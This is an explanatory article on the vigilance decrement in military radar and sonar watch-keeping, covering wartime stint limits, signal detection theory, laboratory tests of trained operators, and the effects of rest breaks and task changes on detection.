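# Watch-length limits, crew rotation and cross-checking in military monitoring

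## Military watch-keeping and why detection falls over time

Military watch-keeping is the continuous monitoring of a radar screen, sonar set, video feed or stretch of ground for rare but important events. People tend to miss more of these events the longer they watch, even when they are well trained and motivated. Psychologists call the ability to sustain such monitoring *vigilance*. The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detections, or the rise in response time, as time on the task increases.

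Discussions of time on duty get confusing because people often use the same word for periods of hours and periods of minutes. A *watch* is the whole period a person is on duty at a monitoring post, commonly three to twelve hours. A *stint* is an unbroken period of looking at or listening to the display within a watch, so a four-hour watch might include four half-hour stints with other duties between them. A *watchbill* is the schedule of hours on and off watch over several days. A "3/9" watchbill means three hours on and nine off.

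### A radar post and a sonar post

Systematic research on the problem began with airborne radar in the Second World War. Aircraft of Coastal Command, the Royal Air Force's maritime arm, searched the Bay of Biscay for surfaced German submarines (U-boats). The radar operator watched a cathode-ray tube for a "blip", the small mark made by a U-boat's echo. Waves also sent back echoes, and these "sea returns" spread further across the tube as the aircraft climbed. Other aircraft could leave a mark that looked like a contact and then vanished. The operator reported a likely blip to the pilot, who could turn towards it and attack. If the operator missed a blip at night or in cloud, the rest of the crew would probably never know the U-boat was there.

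Real contacts were scarce. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) puts U-boat traffic through the Bay in the middle of 1943 at only about 60 boats a month. The command's Operational Research Section, the scientists who analysed its operations, counted contacts per 1,000 hours of flying and used the formula

K = aE/1,000 + b

Here K is the number of contacts per 1,000 hours, a is the area in square miles that an aircraft searches in an hour, E is the number of surfaced U-boats per million square miles, and b is the number of blips per 1,000 hours from something other than a U-boat. For example, with illustrative figures of 1,000 square miles searched an hour and 20 boats per million square miles, the U-boat term is 20 contacts per 1,000 hours. That is one in 50 hours of flying, so an operator could finish several patrols without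 a U-boat contact.

A sonar operator in a submarine or warship does much the same job, largely by ear. The operator listens for propellers and machinery against the noise of the sea and other ships, often with a screen that plots the same sound, and reports a bearing to a supervisor or the officer in charge of the watch. How much the operator can hear depends on what the target is doing. The Air Ministry history judges the sonobuoy, a listening buoy dropped by aircraft, ineffective against U-boats on passage but promising near convoys, because a boat had to travel fast to attack and so made more noise. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that people generally detect more signals by ear than by eye, that their performance declines less when listening, and that they do better when a signal is both seen and heard than with either alone.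 But the decrement also occurs in listening tasks.

### Missed contacts and withheld reports

An operator who stays silent while a submarine is on the screen may have failed to tell it from the clutter, or may have seen something and decided it was not worth reporting. Signal detection theory, which Gawron (2019) sets out for this kind of work in *The Watching*, separates these two explanations. *Sensitivity* is how well the operator tells contacts from clutter, and the *response criterion* is how much evidence the operator wants before reporting. A report is a *hit* if a contact is present and a *false alarm* if there is only clutter. Silence is a *miss* if a contact is present and a *correct rejection* if there is only clutter.

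Suppose an instructor runs a drill with 100 real contacts and 100 patches of clutter, far more contacts than a crew would see on any patrol. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve.

| Operator | Hits | Misses | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84 | 16 | 16 | 2.0 |
| Later, more reluctant to report | 69 | 31 | 7 | 2.0 |
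| Later, worse at telling contact from clutter | 69 | 31 | 16 | 1.5 |

Hits fall by 15 in both of the later cases, so telling them apart requires counting false alarms as well. The reluctant operator reports fewer contacts but also raises fewer false alarms on clutter, and still discriminates between the two as well as before. The other operator misses more contacts without any drop in false alarms, which means discrimination has worsened.

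Reluctance can be quite sensible. Gawron gives the rule for the best criterion, β, which is how many times likelier a mark should be under "contact" than under "clutter" before the operator reports it:

β = [P(clutter) / P(contact)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If clutter outnumbers contacts 99 to 1 and all four outcomes matter equally, β is 99, and the operator should report almost nothing. For β to return to 1, hits and misses would have to matter 99 times as much as false alarms and correct rejections. A navy hunting submarines may well think they do, but an operator who has spent an hour looking at waves is learning mainly how rare contacts are. Gawron also describes a vicious circle in which operators who report less come to believe that contacts are rarer, and so report even less. The decline is steeper in newly trained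 operators than in experienced ones, and it is smaller if contacts are also rare in training.

Researchers have disputed for decades which of the two changes accounts for the decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* mostly favours the criterion. In many experiments d′ held steady while people grew more cautious, and real losses of sensitivity appeared only in very demanding tasks, with faint signals, rapid events or a standard to hold in memory. (Looking for a submarine's breathing tube among sea returns, as Coastal Command's operators had to in 1944, seems to be one of these demanding tasks.) However, people raise hardly any false alarms in most vigilance experiments, and Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, thought that this made signal detection measures unfit for such data. If false alarms are already near zero, they cannot fall any further, so growing caution shows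 up only as lost hits and looks like lost sensitivity.

The review *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment by Thomson and colleagues in which people picked out words for four-legged creatures. For one group, the list included lures, words for creatures without four legs, as often as real targets. When only responses to targets and lures were counted, people grew more cautious over time but lost no sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) brings together later work that also points to a stricter criterion for reporting, along with outright lapses of attention. Much of the decline in hits seems to come from contacts the operator could have reported. Word lists differ from radar screens, so the proportion may not be the same at sea.

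### The Clock Test and the shape of the decline

Early in 1944 the Operational Research Section tried to find out whether radar operators got worse during a spell at the set. It had no record of the blips that operators missed, so it worked from the ones they found. If operators stayed equally efficient, the share of contacts that came after, say, 70 minutes should keep step with the share of spells that lasted that long. It did not. Efficiency peaked after about a quarter of an hour, fell off rapidly, and stayed low after about 40 minutes. The average spell at the time had been well over an hour. (The Air Ministry history calls these spells "watches"; in the terms used above they were stints.)

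In 1943 the British commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to look into missed submarines, and he studied the question in the laboratory. His Clock Test copied the monotony of watching a radar set. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface, one equal step every second. Now and then it made a double jump, which the participant had to report. There were about a dozen double jumps in 20 minutes, so at most about one movement in a hundred was a signal. The main session lasted two hours.

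Detections fell by about 10 per cent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. Results from the laboratory and the aircraft both showed a steep early loss followed by a long stretch at a lower level. They differed in the first few minutes, when Coastal Command's operators were still improving, perhaps because they needed time to get used to the picture and adjust the set. Nobody had to do this when watching a clock hand in the laboratory. The researchers drew on both findings when they urged the command to adopt a half-hour limit.

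Warren Teichner, working under a US Navy contract, later examined how widely the pattern held by pooling 37 studies of simple visual signals in a 1972 report. Plotted together, the results showed no pattern. One appeared only when he sorted the studies by initial detection rate. Detection then fell by an average of about 10 percentage points, with half of the drop occurring by 15 minutes and nearly all of it by 35. In his 1974 summary, which later writers usually cite, he reported that the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

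These figures are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. Teichner drew his curves by eye, and he complained that hardly any of the experiments met his own standards. Few had measured how well people did before the session started, so he took the best score from the first half hour as the starting level. This could overstate the later fall, because the best of several noisy scores is likely to be too high, or understate it when the score was an average over the whole half hour and already included much of the fall. The 10-point loss is also an average with a wide spread around it. Losses were larger on tasks that kept the eye moving, and Teichner's main curves exclude experiments with a continuously sweeping clock hand, where losses were usually far greater. He attributed the extra loss to eye fatigue. The starting level mattered too, since if a fresh operator would detect a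 faint contact only half the time, those initial misses are a bigger problem than the 10 points lost later.

High stakes evidently do not abolish the decline in detection during military monitoring, though they may well change its size. The decline in the Coastal Command figures occurred among crews on real patrols. Soldiers at a simulated sentry post, who watched a realistic scene for pop-up silhouettes over three hours, also grew slower to detect them, and their mood went from vigour to fatigue. Peter Hancock has argued that the decline is largely a product of the laboratory, where people are given a pointless task they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study that gives his view some support. It found no loss of sensitivity over time in mammogram reading, where a miss can be fatal.

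### Depletion or under-stimulation

The two main explanations for the decline in detection have different practical implications. The depletion account holds that monitoring is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it can recover. If so, rest should restore performance, a change of task should help only if the new task doesn't draw on the same supply, and company should help little and may even do harm if conversation uses the same attention. The under-stimulation account holds that the task is so undemanding that people's attention wanders. If so, rest should help mainly by breaking the monotony, switching to livelier work should help as much as rest, and company, encouragement or reward should improve detection immediately. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* draws this contrast for rest and reward. The predictions about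 company extend the same reasoning but follow from it much less strictly.

Mackworth's results can be read as evidence for either depletion or under-stimulation. Participants who took a half-hour break after their first half hour recovered completely, which fits depletion. In another version of the test, participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. When it came after an hour and urged them to try harder, their detections rose sharply, which is hard to explain if their attention was depleted. But a break is also a change of scene, and a burst of effort might draw on some reserve. Physiological evidence favours the view that monitoring is hard work. In one three-hour experiment, a supposedly under-stimulating monitoring task raised stress hormones, as did a busy task with levers and pedals. However, people report that their minds wander more as a session goes on, and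 more engaging tasks can improve performance.

Newer theories try to combine the two accounts. Resource-control theory, for example, holds that the supply of attention stays constant but people gradually lose control over where it goes, so more of it drifts to private thoughts. None of these theories has won general agreement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still count the cause of the decrement among the central open questions after more than 75 years of work. The disagreement matters less than it might for the people who run a watch, because both older accounts support getting the operator away from the screen, though they differ on what the operator should do next.

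### Decline, sleepiness and ordinary misses

The decline in detection during a stint starts within minutes and can affect even someone who slept well. Limits on stint length are meant to reduce this decline, as is *rotation*, which moves a person from the display to another duty or to rest while someone else takes over.

Sleepiness builds up over days of short or badly timed sleep and is worst in the early morning. A sleepy operator may perform poorly from the first minute of a stint and can also decline more steeply during it, which is one reason people confuse sleepiness with the decline caused by time on watch. The remedy for sleepiness is a watchbill that allows enough sleep, since relief every half hour does not make up for a schedule that leaves the crew four hours in bed. Even with a generous schedule, a rested operator still fades by the thirtieth minute.

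Even a fresh, rested operator misses some contacts, because the mark was faint or brief or the operator was looking at another part of the screen. Adding a second person is meant to catch these. In *double monitoring*, two people watch the same signals at the same time and either may report, in the hope that they will not both miss the same thing. In *cross-checking*, someone verifies what a colleague or a machine has reported against the underlying data. This is good for catching false alarms, but it catches misses only if the checker also reviews the stretches reported as empty.

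A unit that keeps decent records or plants test contacts can get some idea of why its operators miss contacts. If misses rise with minutes at the display, the stints are probably too long. If they rise through the night or over a run of days, the watchbill is the likely cause. If fresh and tired operators miss contacts equally often, shorter stints and longer sleep will probably help little, and the choice is between a clearer display and a second observer.

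## Limits on continuous time at the display

If most of the decline in detection happens in the first half hour, an obvious remedy is to relieve the operator before detection has declined much. During the Second World War, British and American orders limited time at the display to 30 or 45 minutes, based on fairly thin evidence. Tests of trained operators have since given mixed results. In some, performance dropped well before an hour had passed, but one group of submariners held steady for more than two hours.

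### The wartime rules

In 1943 the psychologists Norman Mackworth and Kenneth Craik sent Coastal Command preliminary notes on how long an operator should watch ASV Mark III, an airborne radar for finding U-boats. According to the Air Ministry history, the Cambridge psychologists and the command's own scientists independently arrived at the same maximum of 30 minutes. Coastal Command accepted their evidence but told crews to change operators every 45 minutes. The history gives no reason for the extra 15 minutes.

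*Coastal Command Tactical Instruction 41*, an aviation forum post by k9kiwi, transcribes the order that crews received. The order made the aircraft's captain responsible for organising the watch at the radar tube. Nobody was to watch for more than 45 minutes "when possible", and operators then had to spend at least an hour on some other duty before going back. The order probably dates from 1943, because it describes U-boats that stay on the surface and fight back as a recent development. If so, the 45-minute rule predates the Operational Research Section's analysis of its patrol records in early 1944, and Craik and Mackworth's notes are the more likely source of the rule.

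The hour away matters as much as the 45-minute limit because it determines how many trained operators an aircraft needs. If n operators take turns watching for s minutes each, each is away from the tube for (n − 1)s minutes between stints. Two operators who change every 45 minutes get only 45 minutes away, so the rule requires three. A half-hour limit with the same hour away would also require three, but a ten-hour patrol would then involve 19 changes of operator instead of about 13. That may be why the command preferred the longer stint. An aircraft with only two trained operators could not keep the rule, which would explain the words "when possible".

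The Operational Research Section also found that aircraft with large crews picked up more targets than aircraft with small ones. More frequent relief at the radar could be part of the reason, though large crews also had more lookouts and probably flew in a different type of aircraft. At least two lookouts were always on duty, and they changed every half hour where possible. The command therefore applied the scientists' half-hour figure to lookouts and set a looser limit for radar operators, even though the scientists had studied radar operators.

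The US Navy also chose the half hour for radar, in the United States Fleet's 1945 *Radar Bulletin No. 6 (RADSIX) CIC Manual*. A CIC, or combat information center, is the compartment where a warship's crew collects and plots reports from radar, sonar and lookouts. The officer in charge of the watch there was responsible for keeping the radar operators alert. He had to rotate them at least every half hour, impress on them that the ship's safety might depend on them, and relieve the monotony by giving them different jobs during the watch. Unlike Coastal Command's order, the rule was not qualified by "when possible". But it set no minimum time away from the screen, so an officer short of people could send an operator back after five minutes and still comply.

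British and American orders both gave eye strain as a reason for the limit, and many American radar operators feared that the screen was permanently damaging their sight. The US National Defense Research Committee sponsored tests of this and reported them in *Human Factors in Military Efficiency* (1946). Researchers compared 244 operators at air-warning stations in Florida with 112 students who had spent little or no time in front of such a screen. They found no significant difference in sharpness of sight, eye-muscle balance, depth perception or colour vision. Operators with at least 18 months at the screen saw as well as those with two months or less. Long sessions did cause tired eyes and headaches, but the operators said that reading for too long did the same. The case for a limit therefore has to rest on the signals that operators miss.

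### From half an hour to eight hours

American practice varied far more than the manual suggests. The National Defense Research Committee found that operators at the Florida stations worked shifts of six or eight hours and changed jobs within them. They usually stayed at the screen for 30 minutes and seldom for more than an hour, so an eight-hour shift included only about two hours of watching the screen. The crew of an early long-range search radar had four men, who changed places every 30 minutes to an hour. One found targets on the screen, one read off the bearing, one plotted the position and one telephoned the reports. Rotation there required almost no extra men, because the crew had to do the other three jobs anyway.

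Airborne operators on antisubmarine patrol often worked the radar for four to eight hours without relief, although Coastal Command set its 45-minute limit for much the same task. The committee's account suggests that the length of a stint depended mainly on how many people were available. It also criticises the four-man radar as clumsy and suggests that a better layout would have let one or two people run it, but a single operator would have had nobody to rotate with.

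Drone crews face a similar difficulty. In *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators*, a report for the Canadian forces, Aghaei, Burns and Morita (2011) accept that rest breaks help people sustain attention but doubt that breaks are always practical in military drone operations. They tried a vibrating belt as a substitute. In the first phase, with 98 participants, they found no significant evidence that the belt prevented the decline in attention.

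Shift length is a poor guide to how long operators watch a display without a break. *Waking up with a fresh perspective* (Riendeau, 2019) describes the crews at North Bay, Ontario, who watch Canadian airspace for NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command. They work two 12-hour days followed by two 12-hour nights, but this schedule does not limit their continuous time at the console.

### Tests on trained operators

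The fullest wartime test of the limit used eight men whom researchers had already trained to a high standard. For four hours a day on 17 successive days, they searched an A-scope, a radar screen that shows each target as a spike on a horizontal line. A training device generated background noise and added 1,116 signals per session, some weak and some strong, at rates from zero to 12 a minute. The men had to notice each signal and read its bearing.

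On the first two days, the men showed no appreciable loss in performance over the four hours. On the third day, the researchers compared successive 20-minute blocks and found a significant loss after 40 minutes. The loss tended to worsen over the following days. The men missed more signals, read bearings less accurately and became more erratic. The National Defense Research Committee concluded that daily stints should not exceed 40 minutes, but that an occasional four-hour session was tolerable if the operator then rested for at least a day. It suggested limiting each stint to 30 minutes or less when an operator had several in one day, although the experiment had not tested this.

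The 40-minute figure is rough. With only eight men and 20-minute blocks, the study could easily have missed a small loss earlier in the session. It is also unclear what carried over from one day to the next. According to the report, the rest between sessions should have been enough for recovery from physiological fatigue. Boredom seems at least as likely as fatigue, since the men repeated the same drill for more than two weeks.

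Russotti and Greeb (1973) reported a more reassuring result in *Aural Detection Performance over a 129 Minute Simulated Sonar Watch*. They tested 18 sonar operators from US Navy submarines, with 1 to 11.5 years of experience. Each operator sat alone at a simulated set and turned a handwheel to sweep the listening direction through a ship's noise. A contact was audible only within 36 degrees of its true bearing and was loudest when the wheel pointed straight at it.

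The session consisted of three periods of 43 minutes. Each began with 25 minutes of recorded sound containing five contacts. In the remaining 18 minutes or so, the researchers used a sixth contact to find the sound level at which the operator detected it half the time. They started with the contact too faint to hear. If the operator swept across it three times without reporting it, they made it 2 decibels louder. Once the operator had reported its bearing to within 5 degrees, they moved it and made it 2 decibels fainter.

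That level did not change significantly over the 129 minutes, and it did not differ significantly from a measurement on the previous day, when the operators knew that a contact was always present. More experienced operators did no better than the others (the correlation between years of service and performance was only −0.11).

There were six contacts in 43 minutes, each lasting between three and seven minutes, so an operator had something to find for 88 to 95 per cent of the recorded time. The researchers also confirmed or rejected every report, which no one can do on a real patrol. An operator who became more reluctant to report would have needed louder contacts in this test, but the frequent contacts and prompt confirmation gave operators little reason to become reluctant. The operators had also taken off their wristwatches, and Russotti and Greeb thought that performance might have fallen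 if the operators had known how much time had passed.

The two researchers attributed the steady results to the frequency of contacts. A navy most needs a time limit for the harder case, in which a trained operator hears nothing for two hours and then has to detect a contact. The researchers thought this case would make a poor laboratory test, however, because people who will willingly listen to an empty sea aboard ship lose interest when they know the situation is contrived.

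The radar experiment gives another reason to be careful with the sonar result, which came from a single session. The eight men in the radar experiment also performed steadily for four hours on the first two days, but not on later days, so a single session would have shown no decline. Both studies suggest that trained people can maintain their performance through one long session when there is plenty to detect.

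Neither experiment took place on a real watch. Pigeau (1995), in *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection among NORAD Surveillance Operators*, measured how long operators took to notice an aircraft on a radar display, which is the first step in the task performed at North Bay. Their performance declined over time, though less than in laboratory studies, and the midnight shift was particularly prone to the decline. Performance also varied with the area an operator covered. A steady supply of aircraft may have limited the decline. Riendeau's figure, from a quarter of a century later, is more than 200,000 flights a year, or about 23 an hour for the whole sector. Even a fraction of that would be far more than a submarine hunter could expect.

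In civil aviation, SKYbrary's *Attention and Vigilance (OGHFA BN)*, a briefing note for aircrew, describes results for air traffic controllers whose task was to detect aircraft. Controllers who alternated 20 minutes of watching with 20 minutes of rest responded faster than those who alternated 60 with 60, especially at night, although both groups rested for half the time. This supports a limit below an hour, but the military limits of 30 and 45 minutes fall between the two lengths compared, so the results cannot show whether 20 minutes is better than 30.

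### What moves the limit

Much of the disagreement between these results probably comes from differences between the tasks. Coastal Command's operators could go for several patrols without a U-boat contact, while the American training device produced nearly five signals a minute. A limit that suits one task may be wrong for the other.

The rate of real signals affects how willing people are to report. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report any row with one slightly larger disk. Such rows made up between 2 and 36 per cent of the total. When they were common, people reported more of them but also raised more false alarms. As the session went on, people became more cautious, particularly where the larger disks were rare, but they remained just as able to tell the two kinds of row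 apart. Colquhoun had noticed in earlier work that false reports rose and fell with correct ones, and the Royal Navy had similar results.

A quiet watch calls for shorter stints at the screen than a busy one. A supervisor may be tempted to leave an operator there longer when nothing is happening, because the work looks easy and each change of operator is a nuisance.

Clutter makes it harder to keep watching well, whereas more frequent real signals make it easier. In a two-hour simulation of air traffic control, 48 men watched displays with 4, 8 or 16 targets, and ten signals occurred in each half hour regardless of the number of targets. Only the men with 16 targets became slower as the session went on, mainly because very slow responses became more frequent. SKYbrary likewise reports that people detect a smaller share of signals when more irrelevant events occur per minute. The worst display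 for an operator therefore has a lot of clutter and hardly any contacts, which is roughly what an airborne radar shows over a rough sea.

The useful stint is also shorter when signals are faint or brief, which Gawron lists among the conditions under which detection falls most over time. An operator whose attention is fading has many chances to notice a contact that stays on the screen for several minutes, but perhaps only one if it appears for a few seconds. When U-boats began to use the schnorkel, a breathing tube that let them recharge their batteries under water, the average radar range fell to about a third of that for a surfaced boat. The echo then appeared at about the same range as reflections from the waves, and operators missed many of these targets. Coastal Command's scientists had worked out their half-hour limit largely from easier targets. The right limit for schnorkels was probably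 shorter, although no limit could have made up for an echo hidden by those reflections.

Memory load also matters, because sensitivity itself can fall when operators have to compare what they see or hear with a remembered standard. Participants in a study by Aghaei and colleagues had to remember how long a light or sound usually lasted to notice when its duration changed. Performance declined in every condition, for listeners as well as watchers, although listeners did better overall. A sonar operator who has to remember how a propeller sounded ten minutes ago has a similar task. This is another reason not to apply the 129-minute result to all sonar work, because the noises in the study that produced it were easy to tell apart.

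The NORAD operators were most vulnerable on the midnight shift, and the controllers gained most from short stints at night. A single limit for the whole 24 hours will therefore be too long at night or needlessly strict by day. Shorter stints also stop helping when people have gone too long without sleep. SKYbrary describes a study in which twelve people did a 34-minute watching task every three hours during 64 hours without sleep. After 24 hours awake, they did worse from the start of the task than they had when rested.

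Heat also matters because radar and sonar operators often sit in small, closed rooms full of equipment. Experiments from the 1950s onwards found that performance on watching tasks dropped markedly at 30°C and much less at 26°C. The National Defense Research Committee thought radar operators were especially exposed to the climate because they worked in darkened, partly enclosed rooms, and recommended schedules that took this into account.

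All of these conditions can change within a single watch, which is a reason to give the person in charge some discretion. Coastal Command's captain could relieve an operator early, or extend the stint when relief was impossible. The US Navy's officer could shorten a stint but not extend it. The American arrangement seems safer, because stints need to be shortest on quiet nights when everyone is tired, and a tired supervisor is probably not very good at noticing that the operator has become less alert.

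### What a shorter limit buys

The average decline that Teichner found gives a rough idea of how much each limit helps. Suppose that detection falls by 5 percentage points in the first 15 minutes and another 5 by the thirty-fifth minute, then stays level, and that each operator returns to the display fully recovered. The table shows the average loss over a stint, compared with an operator whose detection never declines, and the number of stints needed to cover 12 hours.

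| Length of stint | Average loss (percentage points) | Stints in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3.3 | 36 |
| 30 minutes | 4.7 | 24 |
| 45 minutes | 6.4 | 16 |
| 1 hour | 7.3 | 12 |
| 2 hours | 8.6 | 6 |
| 4 hours | 9.3 | 3 |

For stints of T minutes, where T is at least 35, the average loss is

L = 10 − 162.5/T

Twelve hours contain 720/T stints, so the loss falls by about 0.23 points for each stint added. The gain per added stint is the same whether a unit cuts four-hour stints to two hours or one-hour stints to 45 minutes. Below 35 minutes the gain starts to shrink, because the operator leaves before the decline is complete. Going from 30 minutes to 20 adds 12 stints and saves 1.4 points, or about 0.12 points per stint.

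On these assumptions, a unit that thinks relief is worth the trouble should shorten stints to about half an hour, and should have a stronger reason for shortening them further. Coastal Command's decision to use 45 minutes instead of 30 would have reduced detection by 1.7 points on average, a small loss if it meant that crews actually kept to the rule.

A clumsy change of operator can cancel these small gains. A saving of 0.23 points over 12 hours is equivalent to about 1.6 minutes of perfect watching. If operators normally detect 70 to 80 per cent of contacts, leaving the display unwatched for a little over two minutes during the change removes the benefit of an extra relief. Each extra stint saves three times as much if detection falls by 30 points instead of 10, with the same timing.

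The calculation also assumes that operators are at their best when they sit down, but some are not. Coastal Command's radar operators improved for the first quarter of an hour, so a 20-minute stint would have ended soon after they reached their peak. Operators who come from a brightly lit room into a dark one also need time for their eyes to adapt, and the National Defense Research Committee mentions some who wore red goggles between turns to avoid this delay. Listening to sonar does not depend on dark adaptation, so very short stints may be less wasteful for sonar operators.

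Half an hour is a sensible maximum for a radar search over an empty sea, though 45 minutes is tolerable if the crew is too small to change more often. A sonar operator with plenty of contacts can probably continue for an hour or two occasionally, but the radar experiment suggests that this shouldn't be a daily routine. On a midnight shift, the controllers' results support stints as short as 20 minutes, if enough trained people are awake to share them.

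## Rest breaks and changes of task

A half-hour limit does little good if the operator returns to the screen still tired or bored. The gains calculated above for shorter stints assume full recovery between stints, which depends on how operators spend their time away.

Full rest means that the operator stops work. A change of duty gives the operator another useful job, such as plotting positions or telephoning reports. A change of sense or display keeps the operator monitoring, but by ear instead of by eye, or at a different screen. Full rest reduces a crew's available labour the most, and a change of display reduces it the least because the operator still fills a monitoring post. Under the depletion account, full rest should help more than a second screen, while under the under-stimulation account, a lively second job should be at least as likely to help as full rest.

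### Two ten-minute breaks

Researchers working for the US Army tested rest breaks in 14 experiments at Fort Bliss, Texas, between January 1961 and June 1962. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) describes the experiments, which used about 600 inexperienced National Guard trainees aged 18 to 26. Each trainee sat in a soundproof booth facing a 13-inch-wide ring of 20 small red lamps. The lamps lit one after another for about a tenth of a second each, so that a single light seemed to jump round the ring 12 times a minute. The signal was a lamp occasionally failing to light, and the trainee pressed a hand-held button on noticing it. Trainees could smoke and shift about, provided they kept their eyes on the lamps.

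The ring resembles Mackworth's clock, but signals made up a much smaller share of what the trainee saw. A lamp was due to light 240 times a minute, so 24 signals an hour meant one for every 600 times a lamp was due to light, and six an hour meant one for every 2,400. On the clock, about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

In Experiment IV, 20 trainees watched for 90 minutes without stopping, and another 20 left the booth for ten minutes after each of the first two half-hours. Signals came at 24 an hour. The rested group detected signals at a high and almost constant rate, while the unrested group's detections dropped markedly and stayed low. Experiment V repeated the comparison at six signals an hour, with 20 trainees in each group, and the result was similar. In both experiments, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The breaks had no clear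 effect on how quickly trainees responded to the signals they noticed.

The result at the lower rate is based on very few signals. Each trainee had nine in the whole session, three per half-hour, so each signal counted for a third of a half-hour's score. Bergum and Lehr also mention that perfect scores were common under the best conditions. A rested trainee who was catching every signal could have become a little less alert without missing any, so the breaks may not have stopped the decline quite as completely as it appears from the scores.

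After a break, an operator's performance starts to decline again. In a feedback experiment from the same series, trainees watched for an hour, rested for 20 minutes and then watched for another 90 minutes without stopping. Their detections fell again during the second session. With a single long break in the middle of a four-hour watch, an operator's performance would therefore decline both before and after the break.

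The reason the breaks worked is less clear. The rested trainees left the booth, so they had a change of scene as well as a rest. They may also have tried harder because relief was never more than half an hour away. Bergum and Lehr favoured motivation as the explanation, and another of their experiments gives this some support. Trainees who knew that a session would last 135 minutes, and could check the time, detected 18 per cent more signals in the last of five periods than in the fourth. Trainees who did not know the length showed no such increase. However, the informed trainees had tended to do worse than the others until then, and they did no better over the whole session.

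Money had a weaker effect than rest. Some trainees earned 20 cents for each signal they detected and lost 20 cents for each one they missed. They did better than unpaid trainees for the first 20 minutes of an hour-long session, but then the advantage disappeared. Trainees evidently could raise their performance for a short time if they had a reason to.

### How long a break needs to be

Mackworth's participants recovered completely when they spent half an hour away from the clock between two half-hour stints. Shalev calls the time away a break, but See (2014) says in *Vigilance*, a review of research relevant to sentries, that participants alternated the watch with other work. If See is right, the result supports a change of duty as much as it supports rest. Participants returned to the clock only once, so the result can't show whether people would keep recovering through a long watch.

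Giving operators half an hour off for every half-hour on watch is expensive because the display needs a second operator for half the time. Other researchers found benefits from much shorter breaks. See describes an experiment by Adams in which people watched a white circular display for blips of light for 110 minutes and missed more of them as time went on. They improved after a ten-minute rest, whether the blips were bright or faint, long or short. But Adams tested them for only ten minutes after the rest, so the experiment could not show whether the improvement lasted longer than that.

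In Colquhoun's 1959 study of factory inspection, which See also describes, inspectors checked items at a pace set by a machine. Those who took a five-minute break after half an hour missed an average of 9.9 defects in the next half-hour, while those who worked straight through missed 44.1. Defects must therefore have appeared more than once a minute, which made this much busier work than searching for submarines.

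Breaks can be shorter still if they come often enough. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, described in *The vigilance decrement*, people watched for double steps on a clock-like dial and also pressed a button when a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double steps and responded to the flashes more slowly as time passed. Interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced both declines. But in another 1958 study, McCormack interrupted people after 40 minutes, and their response times improved more after a longer interruption, so very short breaks may help less than longer ones.

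There is also some evidence that short breaks stop working after a while. In a 40-minute test by Ross, Russell and Helton, described by See, people judged the lengths of lines and had one-minute breaks after 20 and 30 minutes. Their ability to tell signals from other lines partly recovered after the first break but not after the second. See suggests that a minute may not have been long enough by then. If so, a schedule of very short breaks that works for an hour could fail in the third hour of a watch. Breaks of five or ten minutes in each half-hour or so seem safer, given the results from the inspectors and the trainees.

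The operator also needs to know when the break will end. Helton and Russell (2015) point out in *Rest is best* that people who don't know this have to keep watching for the task to restart, which turns the break into another monitoring task. They think this may be why some studies found no benefit from rest. An operator who sits beside the set waiting for a colleague's call is in much the same position and would probably recover better with a fixed time to return.

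### Rest compared with other tasks

Helton and Russell then tested whether another task could replace rest. In their main task, a small oval appeared on a computer screen for a fifth of a second every 1.2 seconds. Participants pressed a key if it was 25 millimetres from the centre and did nothing if it was 20 millimetres away. The task is hard enough that performance falls within a few minutes.

In the larger of two experiments, 521 students did the oval task for about three and a half minutes. They then spent 1.76 minutes in one of five ways before doing the oval task for another 1.76 minutes. One group rested while the screen showed how much time was left. A second group saw four letters and judged whether a later letter was one of them, and a third did the same with the positions of dots. A fourth group watched for the letter O among Ds and reversed Ds. The fifth continued the oval task.

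| Activity during the interruption | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Change in response time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 | −12 |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | +4 |
| Watching for the letter O | 0.867 | 0.871 | +25 |
| Remembering dot positions | 0.863 | 0.853 | +18 |
| More ovals | 0.874 | 0.831 | +41 |

The sensitivity measure, A′, is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who never confuses the two positions. Its average had already fallen from 0.900 to 0.865 during the first three and a half minutes. Less than two minutes of rest therefore brought people back to at least their starting level, and remembering letters brought them about halfway back. Only the gain after rest and the loss after continuing with the ovals were statistically clear.

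The smaller experiment, with 266 students and shorter blocks of ovals, compared only rest, the letter O task and more ovals. Sensitivity rose slightly after rest. It fell by 0.024 after the letter O task, almost as much as among people who kept watching ovals (0.025). Switching to this other monitoring task did limit the slowing of responses, to 33 milliseconds instead of 70.

Helton and Russell explain the results by proposing that people recover more when the interruption uses fewer of the mental resources that the main task needs. Remembering letters involves neither locations nor sustained watching, so it should interfere least. Their explanation also fits an earlier experiment they cite, by Caggiano and Parasuraman, in which people watching for visual signals got worse over time if they also had to remember locations, but not if they had to remember verbal material. It fits Helton and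 Russell's own earlier studies less well, because either kind of memory load made the decline steeper, though remembering locations did additional harm.

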